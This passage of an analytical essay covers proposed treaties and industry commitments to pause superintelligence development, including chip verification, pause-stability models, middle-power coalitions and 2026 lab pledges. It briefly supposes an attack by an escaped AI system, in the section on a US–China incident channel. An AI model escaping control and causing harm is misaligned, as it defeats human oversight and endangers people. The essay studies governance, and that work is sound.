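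But those allies faced an enemy outside the alliance, whereas the United States and China are the two states most able to create this danger. MIRI acknowledges the difference and expects the threat to become clearer with time. The comparison also suggests the agreement could be fragile, since China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan but resumed it after Japan's defeat.

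Under the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which sets policy, approves inspections and funds the budget. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system. Other states can join the agreement, but they get a vote only if the Council admits them as members. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a veto so that the rules can change quickly as the technology changes.

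The main obligations are listed below. The training limits are measured in arithmetic operations per training run, and the H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Articles | What members accept |
|---|---|
| I–II | They neither build superintelligence nor let anyone in their territory build it |
| III | The Council and the technical body run the agreement |
| IV | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and none above 10²² without approval |
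| V | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s goes to a declared site within 120 days |
| VI | Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory onwards |
| VII | Inspectors check what the chips are doing, and members switch off chips that nobody can check |
| VIII–IX | No research into much more efficient training or better AI chips, with checks on researchers |
| X–XI | Short-notice inspections, protection for whistleblowers and quick answers to complaints |
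| XII | Members may act against anyone who is trying to build superintelligence |
| XIII–XIV | Tests of new models, and a review conference every three years |
| XV | A member must give 12 months' notice before it leaves |

These rules treat founders and later members very differently. A French company that wanted to train a model using 10²³ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre. Once engineers have developed remote controls for chips, the Council could also use them to disable French chips if it could not verify how they were being used. France would have no vote on either decision.

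The two founders, by contrast, can protect themselves. A short-notice inspection requires consensus in the Council, so China could block an inspection in China. A formal finding that a founder had broken the rules seems to require the same consensus. The draft tries to compensate by having each founder use its own intelligence services for verification and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both. Each could therefore discover that the other was cheating, but the Council could not act on it.

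### Finding the chips

The draft's limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed maximum of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with fewer chips could therefore run small experiments without supervision, but could not easily train a prohibited model.

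Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find any data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Governments would have to look for smaller clusters through sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Each founding state would therefore have a reason to suspect the other, since a government could deliberately overlook chips on its own territory.

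Better methods would make small clusters more dangerous. The draft uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

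The draft also relies on stopping before AI systems can do much of the AI research themselves. If such a system already existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people used it, which is harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That judgement may no longer hold. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Reuters (2026) reported the company's own estimate.

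### Taiwan and the other suppliers

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory in these chips. MIRI therefore names Taiwan and the Netherlands, alongside the United States and China, as states whose participation matters. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has a seat on the Council at the start, although Scher and colleagues expect it might later admit states with this kind of leverage.

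They suggest that Taiwan follow its nuclear arrangement, in which it accepts inspections without joining the treaty. But their draft allows only parties to operate factories that make AI chips, and bars them from selling chip-making equipment to non-parties. Read literally, these rules would shut down the world's most important chip manufacturer or gradually cut off its supply of equipment. To prevent this, the agreement would have to state that Taiwan counts as a party under these rules, and China blocked wording of this kind in the ozone treaty.

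China would also have more power over Taiwan than it has under the nuclear arrangement. Any transfer of chip-making equipment, even between members, needs the Council's consensus, so China could stop ASML from supplying TSMC. Taiwan has refused to let Chinese officials inspect its chemical plants and would presumably object to Chinese inspectors in its chip factories. The United States would have some leverage because it could veto equipment for China. The two founders might settle this by approving a fixed list of deliveries to China and Taiwan in advance, so that neither founder needs the other's approval each year.

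### The states that don't sign

A common objection to the draft is that a state outside it could build superintelligence while the members hold back. MIRI agrees that one such project could cancel out everyone else's restraint, and lists several less obvious problems. Members might move forbidden research abroad. Researchers might emigrate to states that still allow it. AI companies inside the agreement would have higher costs than those outside, and would lobby their governments to leave. Monitoring each outside state also costs money, and each member's share is largest at the beginning, when there are few members.

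MIRI's main reply is that outsiders would run short of chips. Members would not sell them any, and the ones they already had would wear out or become obsolete. A state that joined could keep and use its chips under supervision, and richer members would help with the costs. Members would ban imports of AI services developed by outsiders and could impose sanctions on outsider states. They would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and citizens who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The agreement would fund safer jobs for former AI developers, so that other states would have to pay more to hire them.

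This is a strong answer for a state that has few chips and no way to make them. It is weaker for a state that already has many chips and good researchers, because the researchers could improve their methods faster than the chips wore out. MIRI thinks a state short of computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. The four-year calculation above suggests that this delay might not be enough for a halt that lasts decades, though researchers with few chips would probably make progress more slowly than the industry has.

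The draft also weakens its main reward for joining, because outsiders could still get many of AI's benefits by renting supervised chips in member states over the internet. Scher and colleagues say that members could cut off this access if they had to. That would put more pressure on holdouts, but it would also encourage them to build unsupervised chips.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how other states can punish those that pursue a dangerous technology. Both examples seem to suggest that punishment is not enough for an agreement that must not fail even once. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and Iran kept much of its nuclear knowledge through years of sabotage.

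If sanctions fail, Article XII allows members to use cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members that do so must limit the damage to others, give their reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous work has stopped. The Council reviews whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. But a state can act on its own judgement, and the Council could not condemn an attack by one of its two founders without that founder's agreement.

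The threat of force also makes joining riskier. Under the draft, members would gather their chips at declared sites, partly to make the chips easier to disable. A state that joins therefore has to tell its rivals where to strike, the same problem Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections. Some governments might accept this if every member were equally exposed, but the United States and China could defend their data centres much better than most.

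### Leaving the agreement

A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, it has to help the others make sure it cannot go on to build superintelligence. If it tries anyway after leaving, the remaining members may still act against it.

These terms address the problem North Korea exposed, that a state can build up a capability as a member and then leave with it. They also make joining a much bigger decision. A government that doubts the danger, or expects to change its mind, would be giving up an industry it might not get back. Supporters of the draft reply that leaving would be unattractive anyway, because a state outside the coalition would have no chips and face pressure from its members.

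That reply works for most states but not for the two founders. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal and then refused to hand over or disable its chips, China could attack, impose sanctions or resume the race. The United States would have the same options if China did this. Their agreement therefore depends less on the withdrawal clause than on whether each has time to respond if the other breaks out.

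### How long a verified pause can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models that response time for a pause between a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. If the leader stops while it is ahead by *G*, a follower that secretly carries on catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

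months, as long as its research speed stays the same. The follower learns less from the leader as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes longer than the original lead suggests. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up.

However, in the example, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as much computing power as it had at the start and catches up in 5.7 months. The visible gap in AI capability hasn't changed, but the leader now has half as much time to notice and respond.

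Gan then asks whether inspections can still deter cheating. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country before it pays for inspections, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both are back in a race. With a probability *p* of catching it, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2*p*

Once *p* reaches 32 percent, this is no better than the 2.5 from complying. The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must work to reach that figure.

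| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Each country's cost of inspections | What the pause is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, inspections cost so much that both countries would rather race. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If they cost twice as much, it never starts. With a one-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, the agreement ends earlier, at month 14.8.

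Countries can also make the pause more valuable by having the follower commit to as much safety research as the leader. If inspectors verify this too, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. That is still far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would stop in 2035 and restart in 2040.

The example probably makes the follower too weak to represent China. The follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, and most of its progress comes from learning from the leader. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start. Whether two countries with equal AI capability can sustain an agreement depends on how large a lead has to be to be decisive. If it has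 to equal 12 months' progress at full speed, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, no agreement is possible at that cost of inspections.

Greater danger can also make the leader's threat to restart the race less believable. The example assumes that a race between the two carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. In Gan's more pessimistic scenario elsewhere in the paper, the risk is 80 percent, and a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower knows this, so inspections cannot deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable again, but the cost of inspections then ends the agreement at month 10.4.

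Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The calculation also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn and the chance that a third country catches up while the two wait. But whatever the exact numbers, if computing power grows during a pause, each country can break out faster every year.

### Which limits leave a cheat with least

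Members could gain more time by limiting computing power. The MIRI draft lets the Council cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year, to keep a member from stockpiling them before it leaves.

Gan's equations can show how much this might help. In the model, a country needs four times the computing power to double the speed of its research. Suppose the two countries are equal, and the cheating country's secret programme needs to make as much progress as a full-speed programme would in its first year. The table shows how many months that would take, depending on how the agreement affects computing power.

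| Computing power during the pause | Cheating begins at once | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Stays at its initial level | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Falls to a quarter at the start, then stays there | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

The second and third rows also assume that the cheat cannot add chips after it breaks out. An agreement that limits only training leaves the cheat with a growing advantage. One that also caps chip production keeps that advantage from growing, and one that removes chips gives the other side almost three years to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members dismantled the whole chip industry, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

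They decided against this because chips that run existing AI systems are useful, and access to them is one of the draft's main rewards for joining. So the limit that leaves the least to gain from cheating also makes membership less attractive. A cap on production seems the better compromise for two founders that mainly fear each other, since both can keep using the chips they have. The cap would still need the research restrictions, because a cheat with a secret method four times as efficient gains as much as one with four times the chips.

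### An agreement among suppliers

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement requires much less of its founders. An international agency would certify whether a state regulates advanced AI properly, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agreement doesn't halt development, and it could begin without China.

A ban on supplying chip manufacturers can work with few members because a manufacturer needs the design, the machines and the memory, so any one of these suppliers can block production by refusing to sell. In the nuclear trade, by contrast, one willing supplier is enough to defeat a ban. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each independently has an even chance of sticking to the ban. The ban holds 87.5 percent of the time if the buyer needs all three, but only 12.5 percent of the time if any one of them could provide everything.

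This advantage covers chipmaking but not finished chips, which a single dishonest dealer can resell. The agreement would do little about the chips that states already own. It would also give a large state that fails to get a certificate a reason to build the missing stages of production itself. China is already trying to do this, though MIRI describes its progress as slow. An export ban might therefore bring in states that will never make their own chips while gradually losing leverage over China. Suppliers would also have to give up sales in one of their largest potential markets, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group broke down for years over a similar problem.

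### A pause that depends on audits

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would set a threshold of computing power above which AI development needs close oversight. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' security and governance, and would have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The condition makes it easier for governments that disagree about the danger to sign. Suppose a state would lose 10 units from a pause. A government that thinks there is an 80 percent chance that audits will lead to a pause expects to lose 8 units, while one that thinks the chance is 10 percent expects to lose only 1. If the sceptical government is right about the danger, it loses little by joining. The condition may therefore attract states that would reject the MIRI draft, which requires them to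 stop first.

The agreement becomes difficult to sustain when the auditors find a serious danger, because the sceptical government then loses the full 10, just when its developers may be close to a valuable breakthrough. It can dispute the test results, replace the head of its own institute or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues also object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so a pause might come too late.

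The treaty would also need institutes that both superpowers trust. When governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, its ten members did not include China. A network dominated by American allies could hardly order a Chinese company to stop, and China would have no reason to believe that the network would treat American companies the same way.

### A coalition of democracies

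In Amodei's 2024 proposal, democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep rivals from getting key equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any state that supported them. As more states accepted, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they would be better off taking the same offer than continuing to compete.

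The small states in this plan are in much the same position as those in the divide-and-conquer example. Each expects others to join and has little to gain from staying outside. The excluded great power is harder to bring in. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to it and accepting the coalition's terms is worth 40. If it races, it has a 30 percent chance of winning. Sabotaging the coalition's data centres raises that chance to 50 percent but reduces its payoff by 5.

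| Excluded power's choice | Worth, if it can still accept the terms after losing | Worth, if it gets nothing after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the terms now | 40 | 40 |
| Race | 58 | 30 |
| Race and sabotage | 65 | 45 |

If the offer stays open, the excluded power can try to win first and accept the terms only if it loses. If the coalition threatens to withdraw the offer, joining becomes better than simply racing, but sabotage is still better than joining. To get the excluded power to join, the coalition would have to make that threat and also protect its data centres well. If sabotage raised the excluded power's chance of winning to only 40 percent, sabotage would be worth 35, less than joining, and the excluded power would join.

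This assumes the rival believes the offer. A coalition with overwhelming military superiority would no longer need to share anything, so the rival might value the terms at much less than 40. Fear of catastrophe might make the rival more willing to join, but the coalition would still be developing AI as fast as it could. Scher and colleagues reject plans of this kind because nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, whichever side builds it.

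China would therefore probably race, and might turn to sabotage if it thought it was about to lose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) similarly argue that a state's bid for sole control of advanced AI would lead its rivals to disrupt the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They hope this prospect will deter such bids. If it does, that is also a reason not to found a coalition whose purpose is to win.

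Amodei has since put more weight on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Unlike the 2024 plan, global cooperation on pace could not start without China's consent. A coalition that had spent years trying to isolate China would be in a poor position to ask for that consent.

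### Talks between the United States and China

MIRI proposes that the two governments work toward its draft in stages. In the first stage, they would promise not to use AI for such things as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start to track the chips in their own countries. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate mutually verifiable limits, test the verification methods together, and invite other states to join.

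The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither side wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance.

The two countries went further after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called these talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

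An incident channel fits the second stage of MIRI's path. In an emergency, it could, for example, let one government explain that an attack by an escaped AI system was not deliberate. But it commits neither side to training limits or inspections, and Trump showed little interest in either. Days after the summit he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

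## AI agreements that start with middle powers or companies

If the United States and China will not hold back, other actors can still start an agreement and try to bring them in later. Middle powers such as Britain, India, Japan and South Korea cannot seriously compete in a race for superintelligence, so a coalition of them would lack the actors whose restraint matters most, but some of them sell equipment that the leaders need. AI companies can make promises without waiting for any government. A group of them may include most of the actors whose restraint matters most, but it has little means to enforce their promises.

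### Why middle powers would act

Under a 2025 proposal, middle powers would form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. According to the proposal, the winner of the race would become strong enough to dominate every other state. A middle power can neither win nor make the superpowers stop on its own. It may therefore fall back on what the proposal calls "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning.

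Suppose a state values its independence at 100. It sees an 80 percent chance that the race ends without a catastrophe, a 50 percent chance that its patron then wins, and a 50 percent chance that the patron keeps its word. Relying on the patron is then worth 20. If joining a coalition means giving up 10 whether or not it succeeds, joining is the better choice when the chance of success is above 30 percent, even if failure would leave the state with nothing else. If the state is 90 percent sure that its patron will keep its word, relying on the patron is worth 36 and the coalition needs more than a 46 percent chance. Close American allies may therefore be the hardest to recruit.

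In the ten-actor example, members help one another by holding back. Middle powers have little advanced AI development to give up, so their own restraint hardly reduces the danger. They can instead put pressure on the states that are developing advanced AI.

### Export controls, sanctions and force

Members would adopt a system for checking chips and AI research, such as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They would also slow non-members' research by ending exports of AI hardware and software to them, and reduce the income that funds this research by restricting imports of their AI services.

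The import limits would hurt members too. American and Chinese companies make the leading models, so the first members would lose access to some of the best AI systems while their competitors abroad kept using them.

The coalition would also set red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each, so outsiders would know what to expect. As an outsider crossed more lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

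In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence, arguing that the research was as threatening as an armed attack. The United Nations Charter recognises this right when an armed attack occurs, but lawyers disagree about how far a state may act in advance. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would also risk war with a nuclear power, so this threat is the least credible.

### From a fifth of the world economy to the superpowers

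The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to join without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work.

To meet the population requirement, a group of rich democracies would need India or a large number of poorer countries. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan have roughly 30 percent of world output but less than 10 percent of the world's people. The European Union and India would probably meet both conditions by themselves.

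After that, the drafters expect the coalition to grow through tipping, as each new member makes it more expensive to stay outside. Eventually, either superpower could seriously damage the other by joining first, so each would have a reason to move before its rival. If the United States joined, China would face restrictions from nearly all its trading partners, and vice versa.

The AI coalition would be weakest at the start, when its members might account for as little as a fifth of world output. In Hagen and Schneider's climate simulations, a coalition needed well over half to survive a tariff war. Export controls on a few essential goods might work better than general tariffs, but the coalition's strength would then depend more on what its members make than on the size of their economies.

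Isolation is also less likely to deter a superpower that expects the race to end soon. Suppose a superpower sees an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 and loses 10 for each year it is isolated. Isolation deters it only if it expects the race to last more than five years. One critic of the proposal argued that leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous losses to get it first. One of the drafters found this reasonable but replied that economic measures might still slow the superpowers' programmes, which would give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously. According to the proposal, even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks it is about to win.

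### One member at a time

The same critic raised what I think is the main objection. The coalition assumes its members will bear retaliation together, but the United States can threaten them separately and make leaving early attractive. China can do the same in its own ways.

Suppose eight middle powers withhold supplies from the United States, which gives in only if all eight hold out. Each expects to gain 10 from success and lose 2 from the embargo, for a net gain of 8. The United States then threatens one member with trade restrictions that would make it lose another 9. That member would end up with −1 if it stayed, so it leaves and the embargo fails.

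If the eight share the loss equally, each loses about 1.1 and still gains 6.9 overall, so none of them leaves. To break the coalition, the United States would have to threaten every member with a loss of more than 8 and fight eight trade disputes at once.

A promise to share losses is believable here because the embargo works only if every member takes part. If seven members were enough, the other seven might prefer to let the member suffering the losses leave. However, many losses are hard to share. Japan's partners could compensate it for lost exports, but they could not easily replace American troops.

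The drafter who answered the critic called this a good point, said there had not been time to address it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Penalties can keep a threatened member in, but they also make states more reluctant to join. If the American threat lowered its target's payoff by 20, a member facing it alone would end up with −12, and an exit penalty of 12 would be enough to keep it from leaving. But a state that saw an even chance of being the target would expect −2 from membership, so it would not sign.

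The drafter's other answer was that the coalition needs members whose leaders really believe in the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to end in extinction or, at best, in permanent American or Chinese rule would be difficult to bribe or frighten. This is probably true, but few governments have said they expect either outcome, and a new government may not share its predecessor's fears.

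### Inputs that the leaders cannot replace

Several middle powers make things that American AI companies cannot currently get elsewhere in sufficient quantity. A coalition that included the right suppliers could therefore harm the leaders in AI more than its share of world output suggests.

| State | What it supplies | What weakens its position |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's most advanced chip-making machines | Their light source comes from California |
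| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | It can act only by stopping ASML |
| Taiwan | About 90 percent of the most advanced processors | It depends on American arms, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona |
| South Korea | Most of the memory in AI chips | The American company Micron makes it too |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips | It depends on American protection |

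An embargo would stop the supply of new chips, but the ones already in American data centres would keep working. The suppliers' leverage therefore depends on how quickly the leaders need more chips and how soon they could make their own, so each new chip factory in the United States reduces that leverage.

An embargo on both superpowers would also take much more from the United States than from China, because the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. American leaders could reasonably conclude that the coalition was helping China catch up.

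Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests using the same leverage for a different purpose. In its plan, middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China and insist on access to American AI in return. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. They would also host data centres, invest in AI companies and become large customers, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off.

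The two strategies conflict. A state cannot demand that both superpowers stop while threatening to supply whichever one treats it better. A state that has built its economy around American AI also has more to lose from a coalition that restricts imports of it. Forethought says that middle powers could demand a pause, but thinks the United States might refuse, because a pause would sacrifice a lot if the risk of losing control is low.

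Many governments will find access easier to justify than a ban, since it brings visible benefits even if the danger turns out to be small. But they may lose their leverage once the United States has superintelligence, because it may no longer need their chips. Forethought therefore suggests that they demand the ability to disable American data centres if the United States breaks its word. A similar mechanism could enforce a halt, but the United States would have to accept it while it still depended on its allies' supplies.

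### Certifying states

Robert Trager and colleagues described a less confrontational design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for regulating AI and to certify states, rather than companies or individual models. Each state would license and supervise the developers on its territory, and the organisation would check whether it did so properly. The design borrows from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well each country oversees its airlines.

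The reward for certification is better access to trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those states. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so that each new member closed its market to such goods. The Secure Chips Agreement discussed earlier uses a similar certificate but relies on chip exports as the incentive.

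Any state that met the standards could join, whatever its alliances. Suppose a country earns 20 a year by selling AI products abroad, and proper regulation would cost it 4. If certified states make up a fifth of its foreign market and close it to uncertified sellers, staying out would also cost the country 4, so it would break even by joining. A leading AI state might lose 30 a year by slowing its developers to meet the standards. If that is more than it earns abroad, it would stay out even if every foreign market closed to it.

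The import ban has become harder to enforce since 2023 because AI now contributes to so many products. A customs officer can see whether a crate contains chips, but not whether a banned model helped design the machine inside it. Certified states might have to limit the ban to AI services and products that openly use them.

The standards are another problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager's group suggested oversight for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals for international agreements set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the Trager group's threshold but not the highest one. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a warning from the British government's AI Security Institute that tests cannot yet be used to certify that a model is safe. An organisation could still certify that a state runs the required tests and acts on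 the results, but this is a weaker assurance.

### When membership gains value as it grows

Companies could also create a regime of their own. A simple model posted online in 2026 describes when an AI developer would voluntarily join such a regime and then obey it. In the model, membership becomes more valuable as coverage rises. Coverage is the share of leading AI capacity that is both inside the regime and credibly checked, so a developer that signs but lets no one check its work adds nothing to it.

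A developer can join and comply, join and cheat, or stay out. Its payoffs are

comply: *V* − *C* − *hF*

cheat: *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*

stay out: 0

Here *V* is the value of membership, *C* is the cost of compliance, *G* is the gain from cheating, and *H* is the cost of hiding it. *F* is the penalty, which may be a fine or the loss of a licence. Members who cheat receive the penalty with probability *p*, and honest members receive it by mistake with probability *h*.

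In the model's main example, membership would be worth €800 million at full coverage. Coverage is 60 percent, so the value of membership, *V*, is €480 million. Compliance costs €200 million, cheating brings in €350 million, and hiding it costs €100 million. A member that cheats has a 50 percent chance of paying a €1.46 billion penalty, and an honest member has a 6 percent chance. The first row below shows the result, and the other rows change one or two of these numbers.

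| Case | Comply (€ million) | Cheat (€ million) | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage is only 30 percent | −48 | −240 | 0 |
| Inspectors catch only 25 percent of cheats | 192 | 365 | 0 |
| The same, with the penalty doubled | 105 | 0 | 0 |

A developer does better as an honest member than outside the regime only if coverage is above 36 percent. The regime therefore has to start with several large members or offer members a benefit that doesn't depend on coverage. For example, government contracts worth €288 million to each member would make honest membership break even from the start.

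A larger penalty can make up for weak inspections, but it also hurts honest members more when inspectors make mistakes. In the last row, coverage has to reach 47 percent before honest developers want to join. Better inspections deter cheating without this side effect.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that staying out is always worth nothing. In a race, outsiders gain when members slow down. If an outsider could take €500 million of business from its rivals at full coverage, and proportionately less at lower coverage, honest membership would be worth more than staying out only above 96 percent coverage. The regime would then need nearly every developer to join at once, and the last ones would have the most to gain by refusing.

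### What the developers have promised

Leading developers have made several public commitments since July 2026, but none of them sets a speed limit.

| Date in 2026 | Commitment | Who made it | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Call for tools to slow AI development if necessary | More than 1,200 employees | It binds no company |
| September 12 | Outside evaluators with employee-level access | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No |
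| September 12 | Common standards and limits on progress | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive | Yes |
| September 29 | Safety controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies | No |

The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to help build the tools that a slowdown would require. According to Fortune (2026), its signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They signed as individuals, although some of them have the power to slow their own companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that survival requires the labs to coordinate.

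*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps towards slowing AI development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes who must act at each step. In the first, Anthropic would admit independent evaluators whatever its rivals did. The second, limiting progress, would need the other leading companies in democratic countries to take part, with help from governments where necessary. The third would need authoritarian governments too. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

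Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Those talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals can rely on these promises only if they know whether each company is keeping them. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking every leading developer to admit outside evaluators. It says evaluators should control what they publish and have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

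Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information without seeking approval of the full text.

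On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential details from them, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September. In the coverage model, an evaluator with limited access counts for less because it is more likely to miss a cheat.

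Practices can also spread without any agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Amodei explains that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies then often take an interest in the same practice. This may work for the use of evaluators, which reduces a company's lead only a little. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, because a rival can gain more by exploiting one than by copying it.

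### The White House Accord

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a conversation at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Each signatory agrees to monitor its models with internal controls, assign a team to check that the controls work, hire an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

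Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. No Chinese or European developer signed either. The Accord has no minimum participation clause, so its commitments don't depend on whether these companies join.

The signatories met government officials on December 3 to discuss the details. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold their first board reviews. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).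 Microsoft helped found that group in 2023 and Amazon joined in 2024, so both may influence standards they have not promised to follow.

The Accord sets no penalties. In the coverage model's main example, a member that faces no penalty gets €730 million by cheating and €280 million by complying. Customers, investors or regulators could still punish a company that cheated, but in that example the damage would have to exceed about €1 billion to make complying the better choice. They would also have to find out about the cheating, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

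### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can make the kind of conditional commitment discussed earlier by saying publicly that it is willing to slow down only if its rivals do. Lawfare describes one developer's statement that it was prepared to halt its most important and lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. The company gives up nothing if the others refuse, but its commitment leads to a pause only if the rivals accept the same condition and someone can check all of them.

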